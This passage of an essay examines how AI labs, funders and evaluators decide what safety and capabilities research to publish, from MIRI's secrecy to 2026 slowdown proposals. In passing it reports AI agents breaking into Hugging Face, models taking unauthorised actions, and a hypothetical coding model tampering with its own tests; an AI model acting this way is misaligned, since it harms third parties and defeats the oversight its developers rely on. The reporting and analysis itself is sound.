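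The group would have to prove that it had the result first. It could do this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint in 2019. This short code, computed from the group's notes, would reveal nothing about them but could later confirm that they existed at the time. The comparison would still omit results that nobody rediscovers, which might include both the most valuable secrets and the most worthless.

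A group could also release old results for others to judge, but it would naturally choose the ones it considered harmless, which would make its caution look excessive. A fairer test would be to let a few outsiders whom both sides trust read a random sample of all the withheld results and estimate how much each would have helped safety and capabilities. If most of MIRI's secret results were useless for both, outsiders would have lost little directly from the secrecy, though MIRI might still have made more progress with their criticism.

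Soares's claim that privacy helps research would be easier to test. The same researchers could alternate between weeks in which they expect to publish their notes and weeks in which they expect to keep them private. Reviewers sworn to secrecy could rate the ideas without knowing which kind of week they came from. This would test only the early stage of research, where Soares expected privacy to help most, not the later stage, where Kmett needed feedback.

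## How companies and funders have decided

AI companies and funders have had to make rules about publication without that kind of evidence. A company's reasons for withholding research are also harder to judge than MIRI's, because the company may profit from keeping a discovery secret.

### OpenAI's charter and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it was publishing most of its AI research. It expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to selective publication, with the type of research as the main test of what to publish. OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought safety work and advocacy alone would give it too little influence.

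OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and design, its training data and method, and the hardware and computing power used, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company's secrecy was mainly due to competition. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes an interview in which Sutskever called it a mistake to have shared powerful AI openly, but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Mollman suggests that OpenAI may also have been secretive because describing its training data could have exposed it to copyright claims. When an interviewer asked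 Sutskever whether the data was free of pirated material, he didn't reply.

Rivals could still learn something useful from the GPT-4 report. OpenAI had accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It published the curve but gave computing power only relative to GPT-4, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 had used. The curve could reassure an executive deciding whether to pay for a very large model, even if the executive didn't know how GPT-4 was trained.

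OpenAI was much more open about safety. For example, it explained how it taught GPT-4 when to refuse a request. A separate copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. It reported that its safety measures together made GPT-4 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. It also reported that RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, the kind of comparison Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked safety researchers to publish.

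Some of this safety work would also help a rival build a better product. To reduce made-up statements, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a question, list the errors in its answer and rewrite it without them. If GPT-4 found no errors in the rewrite, both versions became training data for the reward model. Otherwise, it tried again, up to five times. Any company with a good enough model could copy this procedure. OpenAI measured its progress in reducing made-up statements partly with TruthfulQA, one of the safety benchmarks whose scores rise with general capabilities.

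Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI also studied "acceleration risk", the danger that the launch would lead companies to race, lower their safety standards and develop powerful AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this risk, but it released GPT-4 without the further delay. It warned that quiet publicity may achieve little when a model has new abilities that people can easily try.

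The changes OpenAI mentions concern the timing of the launch, the publicity and how it sold the model. None involves leaving details out of a paper. This fits the history of ChatGPT, a product that apparently did more to start a race than the InstructGPT paper did.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published five new principles. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* called them the company's most prominent statement of intent since its charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to explain when and why OpenAI changes its principles, but he does not commit to publishing safety research or to withholding capabilities research. He also says the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect.

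### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic's 2023 publication policy depended on the kind of research. Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities research, which it defined as work that makes models better at any sort of task. A second category, "alignment capabilities", covered training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. A third, "alignment science", covered work, including interpretability, that checks whether those methods succeed. Anthropic said it had regularly released safety research.

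Classifying research as safety or capabilities makes most decisions quick, but the hardest decisions then depend on how those categories are defined. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research even though RLHF makes money. It argues that later safety methods depended on RLHF, that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that developers may invest more in safety if it also makes their models more valuable. But it counts improvements to reinforcement-learning algorithms as capabilities research. A team that found a more efficient way to run RLHF could plausibly put its paper in either category.

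Anthropic's best evidence that it feared acceleration is that it held back its chatbot, Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. A company that only wanted to protect a trade secret would have sold the chatbot and hidden the method. But Anthropic began releasing Claude once the best public models had come closer to it, and this kind of restraint lasts only while a company is ahead of what others have released.

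*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reports conversations with two members of Anthropic's staff. In late 2023, a prominent member of staff said that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. In a more recent conversation, a lead researcher similarly described people who were "generally very free to publish things" but who weighed a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. The essayist got the impression that Anthropic decided case by case, considering both commercial costs and the risk of helping capabilities, and leaned towards publishing. Two unnamed employees are weak evidence about a whole company, and neither conversation shows what Anthropic does in 2026.

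### Google after ChatGPT

Google's researchers used to publish much as academics do. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had encouraged this, and his department had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, he told staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. The danger from AI had hardly changed in those months, but Google had gained a serious competitor that was using ideas Google had published.

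Google DeepMind, which Google formed that April by merging its main AI groups, later adopted stricter rules. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors, and was also wary of those that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models.

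Google DeepMind has continued to publish safety research despite the embargo. It released a roughly 100-page paper on its approach to the safety of very advanced AI, and Nanda's team publicly explained its change of direction in December 2025. But a study that found Gemini more deceptive than its competitors would be the kind of paper that former staff say is hard to release. Nobody outside the company can count the papers that researchers abandoned because they expected the company to block them.

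A six-month embargo may also delay the spread of safety methods more than that of capabilities advances. Some safety researchers guess that mainstream researchers would reproduce a typical capabilities advance within six months anyway. If so, rivals may already know most of what is in the paper when it appears. Fewer people are looking for safety methods, so a useful one might reach other companies six months late.

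### Three motives for the same silence

A company might withhold a result because it fears faster AI progress, because it wants to stay ahead of its competitors, or because the result is embarrassing. To outsiders, all three look the same on the day the company doesn't publish. They lead to different behaviour over time, though:

| Motive | What the company would withhold | When it would be willing to publish |
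|---|---|---|
| Fear of acceleration | Anything that helps people build stronger AI, perhaps including its own products | When safety research has caught up, or rivals already know |
| Commercial advantage | Methods that rivals could use to win customers | When the method no longer gives it a lead |
| Embarrassment | Evidence that its models are unsafe or that it has neglected a problem | When it has fixed the problem |

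Companies often have several motives for withholding the same research. Suppose a company discovers that its coding model tampers with the tests of its own work in 10 per cent of difficult tasks, and then finds a training method that cuts this to 2 per cent. The method might help rivals build AI that can do longer tasks, which could bring dangerous systems closer. It would also help them sell a more reliable coding model. And to publish the method, the company would have to disclose the original 10 per cent rate. Its leaders could cite the danger in public while caring mainly about competition and the disclosure, and they might not know themselves which reason decided the matter.

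A company's product decisions are better evidence of its motives than its statements about its papers. OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 while selling access to the model, which fits Sutskever's remark that competition was the main reason. Anthropic gave up possible sales by holding back Claude in 2022, a decision that commercial advantage alone does not explain well.

A company could also share a withheld result privately with its competitors' safety teams. It may refuse if it fears that sharing would speed everyone up, because those teams work for companies that are trying to build stronger models. But that fear is no reason to withhold a result that only reveals a flaw in its own model and wouldn't help anyone train a better one.

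### Why a company might hold back a safety result

Companies have obvious commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret, and people worried about faster progress may even welcome that. Secrecy about safety methods is more troubling. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a company holds back important safety work for its own gain. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

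Customers pay for reliability, so a company that knows how to stop its models from cheating on tasks loses a selling point if it publishes the method. A company may also withhold research because it expects stricter laws and wants to be the first able to comply, or delay publishing until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit.

These incentives probably apply mostly to everyday safety. A bank has good reason to pay more for an assistant that won't leak its files, but little reason to pay more for one that is slightly less likely to contribute to human extinction, since it faces that risk whichever supplier it chooses. A method useful only against catastrophe therefore has less commercial value to protect, but it also attracts less commercial investment.

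Cost can give a company another reason not to publish. If a method makes a model much safer but adds 30 per cent to the cost of running it, the company may decide not to use it. Publishing the method would then invite people to ask why. A paper that describes a danger without offering a solution can prompt similarly awkward questions. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the past few years, and that papers like these were much harder to publish.

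Other accounts from OpenAI differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. He mainly meant work on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring objections. He and French-Owen could both be right, because they were describing different kinds of safety work. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risks. Gao and Adler agree that some people at OpenAI object to publishing research on existential risk, and differ mainly in how much this had affected them.

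According to the essay, though, most unpublished safety research has an innocent explanation. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend improving the next model. Much safety work consists of small engineering changes that would interest no one at a conference. A company may want to check an alarming result before the public misreads it. Some researchers also worry that models trained on stories of AI misbehaving will learn to misbehave, which is a reason to keep certain papers out of training data, though not necessarily to hide them from people.

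Withholding a safety method has similar effects whatever the motive. Other companies release models that could have been safer, and several teams repeat the same work. Independent researchers have to guess what companies already know. They may waste a year on a solved problem, or avoid an important one because they assume a large company is already working on it.

The essay also considers a possible benefit of withholding safety research. If companies can't copy one another's safety methods, each has to employ its own safety team, which would understand the methods better. Paying for that team would also leave less money for capabilities. This would hold only if careless companies responded by hiring safety researchers, but they could instead do without them.

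The self-driving car industry is a parallel case. For a 2025 study that the essay describes, Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in the industry why companies were reluctant to share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". They also feared that the data would reveal how their systems worked. But a self-driving car company has to demonstrate safety before it can sell rides, so safety knowledge is worth more to it than to an AI company under current laws. Stricter AI laws might therefore give companies more reason to hoard safety methods, unless the laws also required companies to share them.

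Some companies have tried to share safety information. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with these. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of earlier tests of the other's models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic reported worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on some tests of jailbreak resistance.

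Each company let a competitor publish its models' faults. But both said that the models they had released since the tests were better, and embarrassing results are easier to publish when they concern older models.

### What outside evaluators may publish

If companies can't be relied on to publish their own faults, outsiders could. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have changed, according to one person.

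The companies worried that evaluators, who would work inside a company under the arrangement they were discussing, might later take trade secrets to a rival. The proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These measures would protect secrets without changing the text of a report. But readers may need information that a company considers a trade secret to judge how dangerous a model is, and another person with knowledge of past reviews told Reuters that this leads to arguments and deletions.

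Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major deletions.

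Reuters saw a contract that bars some evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. When OpenAI shared GPT-2 with outside researchers in 2019, it could block their papers only on safety grounds. A right to remove anything confidential is much broader. It also protects commercial advantage, and a company could use it to hide an embarrassing fact by labelling it confidential.

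In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR (the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals) and Redwood Research investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, this grew to six days over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the removed information, the report left out nothing important to their conclusions.

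The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that, while drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk that it would discourage other companies from inviting evaluators after a serious incident. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if no contract requires it to and it controls every word of its report.

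More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for broad access, protection from retaliation and control of their own findings. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but doesn't specify how it should work. Until a law or shared standard does so, each company can choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms.

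### Funders

Funders usually decide before the research starts, when they can still choose a project that would do little to advance capabilities. Nanda and Casper both thought the choice of project mattered more than the later decision about whether to publish.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation made the idea a condition of funding in a programme on safe machine learning that Open Philanthropy helped to pay for. The call for proposals excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, but applies to proposals instead of finished papers. The foundation also expects the people it funds to publish their significant findings. If a project met the condition but led to a cheaper training method, the foundation could still expect the team to publish it.

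Private funders connected with effective altruism rely more on personal judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and its procedure is designed to favour projects that at least one of them is excited about. This helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject. It also resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic recommender strongly influences whether a risky project gets money, although the donors make the final decision. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects, leaves decisions to its managers. Neither fund has a well-known written rule about how much spillover is too much or when its grantees should keep a result private.

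Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, evaluated MIRI both before and after MIRI's research became secret. In 2016 it asked outside experts to review several of MIRI's papers, had strong reservations, and gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because the paper on logical induction had very much impressed a respected machine-learning researcher. Neither review would have been possible if MIRI had kept those papers secret.

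After MIRI announced its policy, Open Philanthropy gave it more than $2 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. A committee of advisers close to the effective altruism movement voted on how much to give. The 2020 grant was worth about three times as much per year as the 2017 one, so MIRI clearly kept the support of its largest institutional funder despite its secrecy. The advisers could consider MIRI's public writing, its reputation and what its staff told them in private, but they could no longer rely on outsiders to check the main research.

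The 2020 grant came several months before MIRI announced that its secret programme had largely failed. The failure alone doesn't make the grant a mistake. But a donor with no friends at MIRI had much less information for judging the work than the committee did, a problem MIRI had predicted when it adopted the policy. A new group with secret results and no reputation would be unlikely to get the same treatment.

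### Who has to make the case

These arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody objects or insists:

| Arrangement | What happens by default | Who has to argue for an exception |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's policy from 2018 | The result stays internal | Whoever wants to release it |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | OpenAI publishes most research | Whoever sees a safety or security problem |
| Anthropic's capabilities research | The result stays internal | Whoever wants to release it |
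| Anthropic's safety research | Anthropic leans towards publishing | Whoever thinks the risk or cost is too high |
| Google DeepMind's "strategic" papers | The paper waits | The researcher, who must convince several colleagues |
| Existing contracts with some evaluators | Confidential information stays out | The evaluator, who needs the company's consent |
| National Science Foundation grants | The researcher publishes significant findings | The researcher who wants to withhold one |

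The default matters because arguing against it takes effort. A researcher at Google DeepMind who expects three difficult meetings may decide that publishing a useful but minor safety result isn't worth the trouble. A federally funded researcher with a vague worry that a result could advance capabilities will probably publish anyway, since that worry is hard to defend to a funder that expects papers. Even a company that leans towards openness will keep a result private if nobody has time to write it up.

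Whoever has to argue for publishing or withholding research also needs enough information to make the argument. Under OpenAI's charter, somebody who feared that a paper would speed up AI could at least read the paper. An evaluator who wants to publish a confidential detail has to persuade the company that readers need it, but can't show it to independent experts who might agree. Navaie's proposed committee would help by giving an independent reviewer a say in each restriction, whereas the people who approve papers at AI companies generally work for the company that would gain or lose from publication.

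## How attitudes changed after ChatGPT

People in AI safety were already arguing about secrecy and delay when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. MIRI had kept most of its research internal for four years, and Conjecture had written its secrecy rules that year. In an essay carried by the SSC Podcast in August 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that many people in the field believed unaligned AI could end the world, nobody knew how to align it, and the best hope was to delay it until somebody did. He found it odd that two of the biggest safety teams worked for DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to advance AI.

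After ChatGPT's release, safety researchers argued about publication in much more detail, and some began openly asking companies and governments to slow down. By late 2026, the head of Anthropic was also asking for a slowdown.

### Two lessons from ChatGPT

Some safety researchers concluded that caution was overdue, because RLHF, a technique from their own field, had just helped to start a race between rich companies. Habryka, for example, attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. These researchers thought another safety technique, perhaps from interpretability, might have a similar effect.

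Others concluded that caution about publishing now mattered less, because the large companies were putting so much money and staff into AI that a few safety researchers could hardly speed up its progress.

Both groups could be right, since RLHF appeared when few companies cared about chatbots, and later papers appeared when they all did. Suppose a small industry would take two years to find an improvement and a much larger one would take three months. Publishing it would bring it forward by up to two years in the small industry, but by at most three months in the large one. This is a good reason to worry less about publishing improvements that companies are already looking for, but a weaker reason to publish unusual theoretical insights, which extra engineers may not find any sooner.

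### Asking people to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. Even some people who feared advanced AI disliked the letter. One argued that a pause would let several companies catch up with OpenAI, which could make the race more dangerous. Another expected that researchers who saw regulation coming would work faster.

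That May, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (Soares, 2023) asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI "directly and purposefully". Soares had drafted the request before the letter and the *TIME* article appeared. He called such work highly antisocial because he thought it made everyone's death more likely. He wanted people to build very powerful AI eventually, but only once they understood what they were doing.

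Soares exempted alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a regretted side effect, though he thought some of them tolerated too much of this side effect. He suggested that capabilities researchers try to work out why modern AI performs so well, preferably in a network whose members promise not to use their insights to advance state-of-the-art AI. In April, he had proposed a similar network for interpretability research.

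One reader thought the exemption made the request pointless because anyone who read it would claim to be doing alignment work. Another replied that many people openly consider faster progress a benefit and could also find the post. At least one such person did find it, and argued that holding AI back was the antisocial choice because it prolonged human misery.

A third reader raised a harder case, ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 might have given the creators of AutoGPT, an early language-model agent, their idea. The reader guessed that this had sped up the development of such agents by a few weeks at most, since other people were building similar ones, and thought the tests had done much more good than harm. Soares answered that his request did not cover such work.

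People entering the field were more concerned with jobs than with papers. One engineer struggling to find work in AI safety asked whether it was acceptable to build web pages for OpenAI, or infrastructure for a less advanced company. Someone advised them to build products with existing models and to avoid even supporting roles at companies that push the frontier. Another reader wanted safety organisations to hire such people just to keep them out of capabilities work. A critic objected that this would reward anyone who threatened to go into capabilities research.

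### What the posts show about opinion

The main posts of this period do not move steadily towards either caution or openness:

| Date | Writer | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Christiano | His research on RLHF had done little to speed up AI |
| April 2023 | Soares | Interpretability researchers should prepare to share results only within a closed network |
| April 2023 | Hobbhahn and Chan | Researchers should weigh the risks and benefits of each interpretability result |
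| May 2023 | Soares | People should stop advancing AI on purpose |
| July 2023 | Christiano | Evaluators should share what they learn about models' abilities |
| October 2023 | Critic of individual withdrawal | People who fear AI should stop avoiding AI research |
| May 2024 | Leake | Researchers should keep nearly all ideas about AI private |

Soares had favoured secrecy since 2018, and Christiano had been publishing his work on human feedback since 2017, so each was mostly applying an old view to new events. Leake's proposal was the most restrictive, and several people who shared Leake's fear of catastrophe argued against it. The people who write and reply to posts may not be typical of the researchers who read them.

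### AE Studio's survey

A survey published the same month as Leake's post reached more of those researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, which also does some alignment research. They found nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 for each eligible response. Alignment researchers were eligible only if they had current grant funding. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research, and 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

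Respondents rated several statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". They also leaned fairly strongly against the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

The researchers then guessed how their community would answer, and wrongly expected it to see the two goals as incompatible. They may have made this mistake because the people most worried about spillover write more about it, though the survey can't confirm that.

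Berg and colleagues suggested that respondents thought capabilities research was moving too fast for alignment research to add much to it. That is the second lesson from ChatGPT, but it is the surveyors' interpretation of the responses. Respondents could also have thought that the safety gain was worth a substantial spillover into capabilities.

The statement is a poor measure of support for secrecy. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and someone can want a project done but not published. Soares himself would presumably have disagreed with the statement, since he exempted such research from his request and wanted interpretability to continue in a closed network.

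More than 60 per cent of respondents supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that this wording doesn't separate people who want a full pause from those who want a slowdown. Many respondents evidently wanted AI to advance more slowly but didn't want safety researchers to give up work that might speed it up. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think nearly all the acceleration comes from people trying to cause it.

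These answers describe opinion in 2024 and can't show how it had changed since ChatGPT. About 60 per cent of the respondents had been involved in alignment for less than two years, which means many had hardly entered the field when ChatGPT appeared. Newcomers can also shift a community's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. If 180 of 300 researchers favour withholding and only 90 of 300 newcomers do, support falls from 60 to 45 per cent when the newcomers join.

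There is therefore much stronger evidence, up to 2024, that the debate broadened than that people changed their minds. The debate had been about what safety researchers should publish, and it came to include what companies should build.

### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI is a clearer case of people changing their minds, as they had before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but it moved to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence would not bring better morals. Early in 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research.

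MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments wouldn't agree, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

Bourgon said MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected. The public and politicians had also responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI had expected. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

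One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed, arguing that MIRI's real strength was research and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

MIRI became much more willing to talk about when dangerous AI might arrive, the subject that people had discouraged Jessica Taylor from blogging about. In 2024 it published the results of a poll of most of its researchers, taken the previous autumn. Their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. MIRI did not, however, announce an end to its secrecy about technical results.

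Leake made a similar distinction that May. Leake wanted researchers to keep technical ideas private, but in the same post encouraged them to publish anything that might help capabilities researchers see the danger and stop.

### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

By June 2026, AI companies were publicly discussing a slowdown. Anthropic said that month that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately set the rules.

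In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

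The signatories included several people whose work had been central to the argument about spillover. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. The statement doesn't mention publication, and signing it doesn't mean that they regretted publishing anything.

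They also wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Schulman hoped companies would start designing the tools voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted an actual slowdown and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

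In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter's wording for making it easy to sign. A person could support preparing to slow down without wanting to slow down now or endorsing any particular view of the danger. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many company employees were worried about the speed of AI, but poor evidence of how many wanted an immediate slowdown.

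### Amodei's case for slowing now

Dario Amodei's public position changed a good deal during 2026. In January, he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the least sensible people worried about AI in 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz understood him to be committing Anthropic to the race because others would go ahead regardless.

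In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

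But Amodei didn't think the people who wanted a pause in 2023 had been right. The models of that time could not deceive people well or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show much more about what can go wrong, and he believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

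In December 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had listed a version of this argument among the common objections to slowing down. If safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, the best plan might be to get as close as possible, then stop and do the work. Amodei may therefore have held much the same view throughout and decided in 2026 that dangerous AI was close enough. Someone who agrees with Soares that alignment needs decades of sequential work would say that the years since 2023 were wasted.

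The plan also depends on developers slowing down when the time comes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some readers thought Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing, while others thought he asked for far too little.

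### Anthropic delays a model

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Anthropic would move the start of "pretraining", the initial stage of training, for its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

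Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company would check whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On Habryka's figures, RLHF sped up the whole field by a similar amount, four to eight weeks. But delaying one company does much less than delaying the whole field, because a rival that keeps working may build dangerous AI almost as soon as it would have arrived without the delay.

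Anthropic's pace of work makes the delay harder to judge. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of work achieves as much as twelve weeks did in 2025. Anthropic would therefore lose more progress than it would have from the same delay a year earlier, but the delay covers only the first stage of training for one model, and other research can continue.

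It is also unclear what the delay cost Anthropic commercially. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

### Slowing in public and withholding in private

Anthropic combined its slowdown with more secrecy about capabilities. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar clusters, to protect what Mathur calls its "algorithmic secrets". Amodei wanted a slowdown that would preserve the American lead over China, which is hard if others can steal the methods behind it.

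Amodei (2026) also wanted companies to publish safety methods. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. Other companies can adopt a safety technique once it is public. They also notice when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they did so.

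Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example without leading.

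A coordinated slowdown would require companies to reveal some of what they now keep private. Amodei's September plan gives outside evaluators access to training processes as well as finished models, because nobody could otherwise verify that a company was keeping its promise to slow down. The company would not have to publish those processes.

The safety researchers Soares and Leake treated public restraint and private withholding as complements. They wanted capabilities researchers to stop and alignment researchers to keep sensitive ideas private. The critic of individual withdrawal treated the two separately, and many of AE Studio's respondents seem closer to that critic. But the employees who signed the July 2026 statement wrote that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not yet exist, so a researcher who would stop withholding once governments could control the pace still had to decide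 what to publish in the meantime.
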